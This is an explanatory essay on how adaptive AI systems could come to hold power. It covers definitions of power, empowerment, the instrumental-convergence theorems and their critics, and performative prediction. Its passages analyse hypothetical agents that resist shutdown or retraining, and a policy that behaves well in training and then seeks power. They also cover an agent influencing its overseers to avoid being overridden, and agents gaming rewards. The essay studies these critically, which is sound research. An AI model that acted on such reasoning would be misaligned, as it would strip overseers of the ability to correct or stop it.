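# Why adaptive AI systems can accumulate power over time

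## What does it mean for an AI system to adapt, and to gain power?

An adaptive AI system changes its behaviour with experience. Chatbots, recommendation feeds and software agents are adaptive in this sense. Their developers train and deploy them, record how people use them, and build the next version partly from those records. AI risk researchers worry that such systems, or the people who run them, could gain a great deal of money, access and influence and become hard to correct, even if nobody planned it. They have proposed several mechanisms for this, from the reasoning of a system that pursues a goal to competition between companies. Comparing these mechanisms requires some agreement on what changes when a system adapts and what counts as power.

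### How a system adapts

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output using a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the network on an example, scores the output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. It repeats this millions of times. When training stops, the weights and the tendencies they produce stay fixed until someone trains the network again or withdraws it.

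Retraining on usage data follows the same procedure with different examples. A company logs what people clicked on, which answers they rated highly and where they gave up, then trains the next version on those logs. The system's earlier outputs shape the logs. For example, a feed that shows little except football will mostly collect clicks on football.

Memory changes a language model's behaviour while its weights stay fixed. Within a session, the model receives the earlier steps of its task as part of its input, so they can affect what it does next. Between sessions, the software around the model can save notes to a file and feed them back the next time. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how much within-session memory can matter. Before their agents could do administrative work on a test shopping site, they had to find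 a username and password on a hidden page and log in. OpenAI's GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 runs when its input included its own previous step, but failed to log in when that step was left out.

Developers also choose among variants. A laboratory trains several versions, tests them, and starts the next round from the one that scores best. The product changes from round to round, as a breeder's stock does, even if no single version changes. Any trait that helps a version win the comparison will spread, including traits the testers never thought about.

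Changes to an AI system differ in how long they last and who can undo them. Closing a session erases the memory held within it, and an engineer can delete a file of notes. Removing a habit from the weights requires further training. If many rounds of selection have favoured the habit, removing it may also remove whatever made the product successful.

### State, policy, reward and discounting

The usual vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores. An invented example is an agent that answers customers' questions for an online shop. The *state* is the agent's situation, which here is either logged out of the customer records or logged in to them. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase. In this example, an answer from the public pages earns 4, an answer from the full records earns 5, and logging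 in takes one turn and earns nothing. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "if logged out, log in; if logged in, answer".

Which policy does better depends on *discounting*, which means counting later rewards for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every turn of delay, so a reward of 5 that arrives three turns from now counts as 5γ³. An agent that never logs in collects 4 + 4γ + 4γ² + …, which sums to 4/(1 − γ). An agent that logs in first collects 0 + 5γ + 5γ² + …, which sums to 5γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 the totals are 40 and 45, so logging in is better. With γ = 0.5 they are 8 and 5, so never logging in is better. The two policies tie at γ = 0.8. A sufficiently patient agent therefore logs in because its later answers bring more reward, even though access to the records is not itself rewarded. Formal work on power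 in decision problems addresses whether something similar holds for most possible rewards.

For agents built on language models, Song and colleagues define the policy as a function of both the state and the prompt, which includes memories and written-out reasoning. By that definition, a new memory can change the policy, just as new weights can.

### Three accounts of power

One account equates power with the ability to bring things about, or "power to". *Automatic Authorities* (2024), a philosophical study of power and AI, describes this kind of power as a resource that some people and groups have more of than others. Money, computing capacity and legal permissions all count, since each is useful for many purposes. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why an agent with almost any aim could use such resources. If the agent's policy favours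 some outcomes over others, having more options makes it more likely, other things equal, that the agent can achieve a better outcome.

Another account treats power as a relation between two parties, or "power over". The political scientist Dahl gave what is still the standard starting point in his 1957 paper *The Concept of Power*: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measured this power as a difference between two probabilities, M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the chance that B acts in a certain way if A makes some move and p₂ is the chance if A does not. In his example, a student named Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves the chance unchanged, so M is zero. A threat to fail him raises it to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. M is negative when A's move makes the act less likely, as when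 a father's requests to mow the lawn reliably lead his son to go swimming instead. Dahl confined the relation to human beings, but the formula does not include intention, and it works just as well for a recommendation feed, by comparing how often people watch a film with the recommendation and without it.

Dahl also thought that power could not always be compared. He could get ten students to turn up for an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought the question of who had more power had no answer, because the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability do not combine into a single scale. A claim that an AI system has "become more powerful" therefore has to specify over whom and in what respect.

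The third account explains where power over others comes from. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Emerson argues that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants something A controls, and falls as B finds other ways to get it. A home builder depends on a lender more if he badly wants the house, and less if other lenders will take him. Resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in 1978, applies this idea to organisations. It distinguishes between how much of a resource an organisation buys and whether the organisation could operate without it. Electricity is a small part of an office's costs, but most offices can't operate without it. By the same logic, a firm that hands its customer service to an AI system and then lets the staff go becomes more dependent on the system's supplier, even if the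 system is no more capable than before.

Emerson did not expect lopsided power to be stable. Using an advantage provokes a response, and his equations leave room for four:

- the weaker party can come to want the thing less;
- it can find another source;
- it can give the stronger party a reason to value the relationship more, for instance by granting it status;
- it can join with others so that the stronger party has nowhere else to go.

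He distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its own values so that complying hurts less, but the imbalance remains. For an AI system or its owner to keep gaining power for years, presumably either something has to block those four responses or people have to resort to cost reduction.

Whether humans lose power when AI systems gain it depends on the kind of power. Illegitimate power over a person disempowers that person, but power to do things need not disempower anyone. A researcher who cures cancer becomes able to do more, and so do other people. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) rejects the argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it and one party's gain is always another's loss, since this argument confuses the two kinds of power. The two can still be connected, because an agent increasing its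 power to do things might take scarce resources that others need, or seek control over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. Bales considers whether AI systems would do so partly an empirical question about their goals and abilities.

Power, in a definition that draws on all three accounts, is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including outcomes that others would prevent if they could. The last part follows Emerson, who measured power by the resistance it could overcome. *Influence*, an effect on what people believe, want or decide, is one form of power.

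### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005 as an information-theoretic measure of an agent's ability to reach many outcomes. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry to what the agent later senses. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, write it as the maximum of I(S; A), the mutual information between actions A and later sensor readings S, over all possible ways of choosing the actions. It therefore measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. In a deterministic world, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. For an agent with five moves to make in a maze of 10 by 10 cells, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined cell to 5.52 bits in the most open one, or from about 11 reachable positions to about 46.

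The number of states a person can reach is a poor guide to whether they can get what they want, though. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals, three steps in which to act, and an AI assistant that decides which controls will respond. If the assistant switches on a board of seven toggles unrelated to the goals, the person has 9 bits of empowerment but can attain none of the goals. If it freezes the toggles and makes the goals reachable, empowerment falls to about 3.7 bits, but the person can attain all four. An alternative measure combines the probabilities that the person would achieve each candidate goal if they pursued it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) interprets measures of this type as functions of the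 effective number of goals a person can attain. Such measures are closer to the ordinary meaning of power, but they require a list of goals.

Another limit of empowerment is that it counts only effects the agent can sense. In one of the grid worlds that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent that can push a box but cannot perceive it gains no empowerment from standing beside the box. Song and colleagues point out that the measure also does not capture indirect influence over what others believe and decide, which is a large omission for a system that talks to people all day.

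### Gaining power, keeping it and building on it

A login is a clear example of an *acquisition*, a single gain in power. Song and colleagues estimated a version of empowerment for each action their agents took. The estimate averaged 0.268 bits when an agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones (true values cannot be negative, but the approximation can produce negative estimates). They present the experiment as a case study in power-seeking. The term *power-seeking* is better kept for acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting shutdown beyond what the assigned task needs, and these agents had to log in to do their work.

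To accumulate power, an AI system has to keep the power it gains, and that power has to make further gains easier. An agent that logs in to an account but leaves no notes loses its access when the session ends. If it saves the password, it keeps its access. If the access also lets it create accounts or widen its own permissions, each gain helps with the next. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* distinguishes gaining power from maintaining it with the example of an AI system that helps run an electrical grid. Hacking into extra computers would be an attempt to gain power, while resisting human efforts to remove its influence over the grid would be an attempt to maintain it.

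Simple arithmetic shows why keeping gains and compounding them both matter. If a firm loses a tenth of its computing capacity to wear each year and adds a fixed 10 units, its capacity levels off at 100 units, where the loss equals the gain. If it instead adds 15% of what it already holds, because more capacity brings in more customers, its capacity grows by 5% a year and doubles in about 14 years. But if the yearly loss rises to a fifth, capacity shrinks, even though each gain still depends on the last one. This calculation is possible because computing capacity comes in units, but most power can't be measured this way, for the reasons Dahl gives.

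*Concentration* of power means that a few systems, people or organisations hold a growing share of all power. It can happen without accumulation, and accumulation can happen without it. If ten firms all double their capacity, they have all accumulated power, but their shares stay the same. A firm that doesn't grow can still end up with a larger share if its rivals close down.

To explain growing power, a mechanism must let the holder gain power, keep it, and use it to make further gains easier. A chatbot that talks one customer into one purchase meets only the first of these three conditions.

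### Who holds the power, and whether anyone has to want it

The power gained through AI need not belong to the AI system. Bales begins with three ways humanity might lose power: a group of people could use AI to seize it from everyone else, AI systems could seize it themselves, or AI could spread into so many settings that people no longer understand the world well enough to shape it. Writers on gradual disempowerment have developed the last possibility, in which people lose power without anyone in particular gaining it. Who holds power can also depend on who is able to reverse the change. An agent's access to the shop's records is in effect the shopkeeper's power as long as the shopkeeper can revoke the password.

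An AI system can accumulate power without desiring it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking as "active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power" in ways its designers did not intend. Accumulation is broader, since power can also build up without such efforts. Even a system that does make them can have an ordinary motive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of an AI system managing a company's supply chain, for which keeping options open and acquiring resources may simply be effective ways to do the job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly argues that self-preservation often gives an agent good reason to seek power when others may attack it and it cannot count on anyone to defend it.

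Some philosophers would object that a machine cannot be driven by goals unless it "gives a damn", in John Haugeland's phrase, and that giving a damn requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales gives the objection some weight but does not find it decisive, because future systems might meet the condition and a less demanding kind of goal-directedness may be enough to cause trouble. The objection also applies only to mechanisms that depend on a system's own goals. A company that keeps whichever version of its app holds people's attention longest can produce a more influential app without giving it the goal of gaining influence. A hospital that no longer employs anyone who can do the work without a supplier's software has given that supplier power, whether or not the software cares about anything.

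## Why would a system given some other goal seek power?

The shop agent logs in to the customer records because access helps it earn more reward for later answers, although nobody rewards it for the access itself. The oldest explanation of how AI systems might come to hold power generalises from cases like this. A capable agent can usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that is, with more money, more computing capacity and more time before anyone switches it off. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. If this claim is true, a system with a harmless goal could still have reason to gather resources and resist correction.

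### The informal argument

Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes the main passages of both. Omohundro begins with a robot built to play chess. Unless its designers take special care, he writes, it will resist shutdown, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He called these drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They involve no urge or feeling. A robot that is off wins no games, and a robot with more computers can search more moves, so a good enough planner whose only aim is to win would have reason to resist shutdown and acquire more computers.

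Bostrom lists five convergent means: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, improving one's thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, illustrates the second, which is the least obvious, with an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. If someone changed its goal to having as few as possible, there would be fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives it reason to prevent the change. This matters for adaptive systems because developers normally correct them by retraining.

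Bostrom also proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic connection, so a highly capable agent won't necessarily want what people want. If the thesis were false, one could hope that any system intelligent enough to seize power would also be wise enough to refrain.

Sceptics, including Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, suspected that this argument attributed human instincts to machines. The informal argument is hard to defend against that suspicion because it relies on the reader imagining what a clever agent would do. A proof about agents with no instincts would be a better answer, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to provide one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

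### A formula for power, and an example

Their setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning that it collects the largest discounted total of reward that anyone could collect. They define the power of an agent in a given state as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

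where

- s is the state the agent is in;
- γ is the discount factor, which is close to 1 for a patient agent;
- R is a reward function, which stands for one possible goal, and R(s) is the reward it gives to state s;
- V*(s) is the largest discounted total the agent can collect under R, starting from s;
- E is the average over many possible reward functions, drawn from some chosen distribution.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being in state s, and power should concern what it can still affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a total into a reward per turn. If the agent collects r on every later turn, V*(s) − R(s) equals γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor gives back r. Without this factor, the totals would grow without limit as γ approached 1. POWER is therefore the best reward per turn the agent could get from s, averaged over goals it might have.

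In a small example of the formula, an agent chooses once between two doors. One leads to an off state that it can never leave. The other leads to a room, from which it must go on to one of three end states, which are also permanent. Each state's reward is an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1.

In the off state, the agent collects the same reward forever, so its POWER there is the average of one uniform draw, 1/2. From the room, it can pick the best of three end states. The largest of k uniform draws averages k/(k + 1), so its POWER there is 3/4.

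To find how often the off state is the better choice, write M for the largest of the three end-state rewards. The off state yields R(off) on every turn. The room yields R(room) once and M on every turn after that. Off is better when

R(off) > (1 − γ)R(room) + γM.

The right-hand side averages (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4. A uniform draw exceeds any given number x between 0 and 1 with probability 1 − x, so off is optimal with probability 1/2 − γ/4. An agent that cares only about the next turn (γ = 0) therefore chooses off for half of all reward functions. The probability is 0.275 at γ = 0.9 and falls to 1/4 as γ nears 1, so a very patient agent avoids the off state for about three-quarters of goals, although none of those goals includes survival.

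As γ approaches 1, counting gives the same answer. Suppose the four permanent states have rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and the off state has the highest reward, 0.9, in six of them.

### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues generalise the count by taking any reward function and considering every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose two actions lead into separate regions, and the futures available after the first include a copy of those available after the second, with the states relabelled. Then at least as many shuffles make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. This is what they mean by writing that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. They also prove that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward per turn, which is the limit of perfect patience, does not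 end up in any one particular permanent state if it can reach others. Modellers usually represent shutdown as a single permanent state, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, a ghost kills the player if he goes left, but he can still reach thousands of other final situations if he goes elsewhere. Staying alive tends to be optimal even if almost any other reward function replaces the game's usual score.

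However, more POWER doesn't always make an action optimal. In another of their examples, one road leads to three permanent end states and a second road leads to only two of the same three. With independent uniform rewards, the first road has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but taking it is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour unless the end state only it reaches is the best one.

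The paper also gives an example in which an agent gains power only by learning, while its environment stays the same. For agents with limited knowledge, Turner and colleagues base POWER on the best policy the agent knows about. Otherwise, anyone able to buy a lottery ticket would count as having the power to win the lottery, since she could in principle buy the winning ticket. In their example, the environment has five end states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding a single action among an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, the agent's power is 1/2 before it has learned anything and moves at random, 3/4 when it can find its way to three of the end states, and 5/6 when it has full knowledge.

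The theorems explain keeping power better than gaining it, because they cover shutdown and other irreversible losses of options. They do not show that power compounds. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they did not prove it. They also say they do not yet understand formally when an agent that seeks POWER takes power away from others.

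### Four flocks of sheep behind the off switch

The theorems count states, so their results depend on how the environment is divided into states. The philosopher David Thorstad bases an objection on this. Suppose we replace the single off state in the two-door example with a corridor to four permanent end states, in each of which the agent harmlessly counts a different flock of sheep. Four of the seven end states are now behind the switch, so as γ nears 1, choosing the switch is optimal with probability 4/7. The corridor's POWER is 4/5, compared with 3/4 for the room, so the reasoning that counted against shutdown now favors it.

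Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes Dreamland, a network of states that all connect to one another but never lead back out. If the network is large enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues favours entering it. Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the power-seeking argument with two uncomfortable answers. They can accept the conclusion, but then developers could easily remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. Or they can reply that an intelligent agent would see that counting one flock in Dreamland is much like counting another. But if the number of states matters so little to the agent, the fact that shutdown is only one state gives little reason to expect the agent to avoid it.

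The arithmetic supports him on the second answer. If all four flocks must carry the same reward, they count as one draw, and the probability of choosing the switch drops from 4/7 back to 1/4. The map is the same in both cases, but the agent's goals no longer distinguish between the flocks.

A defender can reply that the real world has the asymmetry the original example assumes. A running agent can affect a company's profits, a patient's recovery or the outcome of an election, and many more goals would distinguish between those outcomes than between flocks of imaginary sheep. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a claim about which goals AI systems are likely to have, and that claim is not part of the theorem.

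### From perfect agents to trained ones

No real system follows an optimal policy, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the counting argument does not need one. They call a way of making decisions *retargetable* if swapping its inputs, such as the rewards for different outcomes, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

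In the paper's example, Pac-Man has three possible outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, he goes to the ghost. Swapping the value of death with that of either fruit sends him to that fruit, so for each assignment of values that favours death, two favour survival. In general, if each setting that leads to one set of outcomes has n distinct counterparts that lead to another set, at least n times as many settings lead to the second set. The result covers an agent that picks outcomes at random, and even a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1, but not an agent that goes to the ghost whatever its inputs.

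How retargetable a learning algorithm is depends on its ability. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to get past deadly traps to collect treasure. An early algorithm called DQN never finds its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms finds a sword as well as the key in the first room. It stays for the key if the key is worth more, but leaves for the sword if a programmer swaps the two values. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and they speculate that sufficiently good ones will produce agents that seek power in the real world. In their view, the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 were safe in this respect only because they could not learn the complicated sequences of actions that seeking power requires, a limitation that disappears as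 systems improve.

Turner and Tadepalli name cases where their result would be no cause for concern. The agent's goals may match human interests, its decisions may not be retargetable, or its immediate actions may be retargetable but not their eventual outcomes. A more basic gap is that the theorem counts possible settings, whereas a developer picks one for a reason. Even if nine in ten reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, a careful developer may choose one that doesn't.

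In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner himself cautioned against assuming that a trained policy pursues the reward it was trained on. Reward determines how the weights change during training, and so affects how the network will behave in new situations, but the network will not necessarily try to obtain reward in them. Developers who train the shop agent on customer ratings might get an agent that aims at high ratings, or one that habitually checks the records and apologises because doing so earned high ratings in training. A theorem about policies that maximise reward applies to the first agent, but not obviously to the second.

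*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) tries to close part of this gap. It assumes that training gives the agent a goal that fits everything it did in training, though not necessarily the intended goal. Several goals usually fit. For example, developers trained an agent to play the game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so its behaviour fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the end.

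Now put a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can either shut down or carry on. The proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose that under some goal shutting down is optimal. Then the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any state the agent could keep returning to, provided the agent is patient enough.
2. Swap the shutdown reward with the reward of one such recurring state. Carrying on now pays better, because the agent can collect the high reward again and again.
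3. The agent visited neither state in training, so the swap does not affect how well the goal fits the training data.
4. With n recurring states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training data therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

With the three end states of the earlier example, the bound is 3/4, which matches the earlier figure even though the models differ. Turner and colleagues let the agent collect the off state's reward on every turn, while Krakovna and Kramar count it only once. At γ = 0.9, counting it once is enough to lower the probability that off is optimal in the two-door example from 0.275 to about 1 in 14,600. The strength of an agent's reason to avoid shutdown therefore depends heavily on how much value the model assigns to being off for the rest of time, which the modeller has to decide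 by convention.

The proof also requires that no reward be negative, which excludes an agent that loses reward on every turn and so could have a very good reason to stop. It requires that the agent cannot get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training, which is an extreme kind of unfamiliarity. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks uniformly at random among all the goals that fit, which lets them turn the proportion of goals into a probability. They list these as simplifying assumptions and invite others to relax them. The last one matters most, since real training surely favours some goals over others that fit equally well, and nobody has shown whether it favours the safe ones.

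*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a policy that already has broad goals its developers did not intend and that predicts when supervisors would penalise it. The policy behaves well in training and earns high reward, which reinforces the goals that led it to behave well. Once it detects that training is over, it seeks power more directly. If this is right, training could strengthen dangerous goals while appearing to remove them. But the policy must first have unintended goals and understand its own situation, and the theorems don't establish that either condition holds.

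### Useful, pursued, or pursued to the point of catastrophe

Carlsmith's case for existential risk shows how much weight instrumental convergence has to bear. In Thorstad's restatement, Carlsmith claims that by 2070:

1. it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents;
2. there will be strong incentives to build them;
3. it will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy;
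4. some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways;
5. the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power;
6. that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the earlier ones, so the chance of the final outcome is the product of six probabilities. If each were, say, 80%, the product would be about 26%. Instrumental convergence mainly supports the third and fourth claims, because power would help with many goals, and it is hard to find useful goals that it wouldn't help with.

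Thorstad objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims: that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may likewise decline to pursue something useful if doing so would set back its other goals too much. Agents may also differ in how far they go. Most people pursue some money, but few rob banks and very few try to rule the world. The argument for existential risk needs a third, much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

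Proponents of the stronger claim usually argue that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning roughly that they will have goals people find undesirable. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely but thinks the degree matters. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. To disempower humanity for its own ends, an agent would have to give human disempowerment almost no weight, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything.

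Researchers have recorded many cases of agents learning behaviour their designers didn't intend. One agent, rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and left the chests shut. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

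That exchange is evidence that a model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it. It is much weaker evidence about what an agent built on the model will do over a long task in which no single step looks monstrous. Only tests and incidents involving real agents can provide the missing evidence. Thorstad's claim that the old examples don't establish catastrophic misalignment is better supported. They show that a system can end up with the wrong goals, but not how far wrong those goals will be.

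His more basic objection is to the theorems themselves. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more ways to shuffle the values so that they favour crime, yet it makes him no more likely to commit a crime. We can learn about an agent from shuffled goals only if its training could easily have produced them. Turner and colleagues do not model training, and they concede that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

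Tarsney explains why results about arbitrary goals might still matter. These results reflect ignorance about what an agent wants, and the argument for catastrophic risk combines them with the premise that if agents tend to seek power by default, it is hard to be very confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency. Tarsney states this premise without defending it. He considers it unclear whether such tendencies will be hard to train away, and he leaves open that future agents may predictably have harmless values. But he thinks the probability need not be high to matter, and writes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent has power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about. Tarsney and Thorstad both hold that formal results about arbitrary goals cannot settle what trained agents will want. Thorstad finds some reassurance in how developers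 train capable agents, whereas Tarsney leaves that question open.

### When options cannot be ranked by power

Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* is a more general challenge to the idea that agents with random goals would converge on power. According to Clark, Gallow finds that randomly chosen desires bias an agent towards keeping its desires and towards choices that leave it more choices later, but guarantee neither. He finds no bias towards survival, and concludes that we should not think the agent more likely than not to promote its own survival. Thorstad reports another of Gallow's arguments, that getting rid of human control could itself close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

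Gallow also warns that the thesis can become true by definition. If "power" means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, everyone has reason to want it. Tarsney addresses this by defining power without reference to what the agent wants. An agent's choices give it access to *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to final outcomes. One position has more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. Tarsney then imagines an agent that has randomly generated goals and always maximises expected value. He assumes only that the process generating the goals favours no outcome in advance, rules out no set of goals, and never makes the agent indifferent to everything.

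Such an agent is more likely than not to choose the position with the larger set of lotteries. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might when an agent acquires a resource that helps with any goal, the agent is practically certain to choose it. It will even risk a bad outcome to get there, if the risk is small enough. Survival fits this account with some idealisation, since an agent that survives can usually do nothing and so have the same effects as if it were gone. Free information also fits, since an agent can always ignore it.

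Most choices, however, make some outcomes more likely and others less likely, and then it is often impossible to say which position gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position X lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Position Y lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome is certain to succeed in X and succeeds with probability 5/6 in Y. An agent that wants only one outcome gets it with probability 1/3 in X and 1/2 in Y. Which position gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

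He makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For any agent of this kind, absolute power is at least as good as every other position, and coming close to it is nearly as good. Instrumental convergence is therefore most useful for predicting the behavior of systems that have a real chance of dominating everyone else. In a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things an agent might want, the usefulness of power may predict little. The argument is weakest for ordinary systems that can gain only a little power at a time, unless small gains eventually bring near-absolute power within reach.

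Even absolute power in Tarsney's sense does not have to come at anyone's expense. If friends are ordering pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each can secure any topping and so has absolute power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. Tarsney leaves to future work the question of when a power-seeking agent would also have reason to take power from others.

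### Goals that people can cancel

In a single-author preprint, Clark replies to the sceptics with an argument that does not depend on random goals. Most goals take time. If people can cancel a goal at any point before the agent achieves it, and cancellation would leave the agent worse off, then anything that makes cancellation less likely raises the expected result. This holds for each goal separately, so Clark does not need to average over goals or decide how to count them. Clark concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to predict what an agent will do. An agent may lose more than it gains by reducing oversight, or may have no means of reducing it.

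The argument also applies to agents that care about people, which Thorstad's bank example does not obviously cover. An agent whose goal is human welfare has a decisive reason not to destroy humanity. But without killing anyone, it could make people less likely to intervene, for instance by influencing those who can override it or making itself indispensable to them. Clark points out that these people are usually a tiny fraction of those whose welfare counts. If 800 people could stop a system whose goal is the total welfare of 8 billion, even if those 800 lost all their welfare, the total would fall by only about one part in ten million. This assumes that the agent simply adds up everyone's welfare, that only the overseers are harmed, and that everyone is about equally well off.

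The argument also assumes that the agent sees no value in correction. Clark restricts the argument to agents that treat both their goal and their competence in pursuing it as settled. An agent that suspects it has the wrong goal may do better by letting people intervene, provided that they judge reasonably well and its doubts are well calibrated. In that case, it has an incentive to keep the override. According to Clark, researchers disagree about how common settled goals are in AI systems, and no one has tested whether any system treats its own competence as settled.

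## When does a learning system change people instead of predicting them?

The arguments about instrumental convergence concern agents that plan ahead for a goal, but a learning system can also come to influence people when its only task is to predict them. Suppose developers score a news feed on how often it correctly guesses a user's next click. The score can rise because the guesses improve, or because the articles it shows make users more predictable. It can also rise because of who leaves, since a feed that drives away everyone except devoted football fans will predict its remaining users very well. The developers presumably wanted better guesses, but the score counts all of these changes as improvement.

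### Predictions that alter their own outcomes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's main example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts also change traffic, because drivers avoid roads that are forecast to be busy. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea back almost a century, to work on economic forecasting.

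In ordinary supervised learning, a model learns from examples with known answers, and theory assumes that the examples come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on the predictions of a model with parameters θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on data from D(θ). Changing θ therefore changes both the predictions and the data used to test them.

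A model can therefore be the best in two senses. It is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of any model, when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas apply equally to loans. Suppose 70% of a bank's risky customers and 30% of its safe ones would miss a payment if everyone paid the same interest rate. If the bank instead charges customers according to their predicted risk, then for every 10 percentage points by which its prediction for the risky group exceeds 50%, that group's actual rate of missed payments rises by 2 points and the safe group's falls by 2.

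The bank's first model learns from old records and predicts that 70% of the risky group will miss a payment. At the new interest rates, 74% do. The next model predicts 74%, and 74.8% miss one. Retraining settles at 75%, where the prediction matches the outcome, so that model is stable. But the optimal model, the one with the lowest average squared error, predicts about 83%, although only about 77% of the group will then miss a payment. The exaggeration adds some error, but it also makes the outcomes less evenly split and so easier to predict. Its error is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model. A bank that cared only about accuracy would do best to exaggerate its customers' risk and make more of them miss payments.

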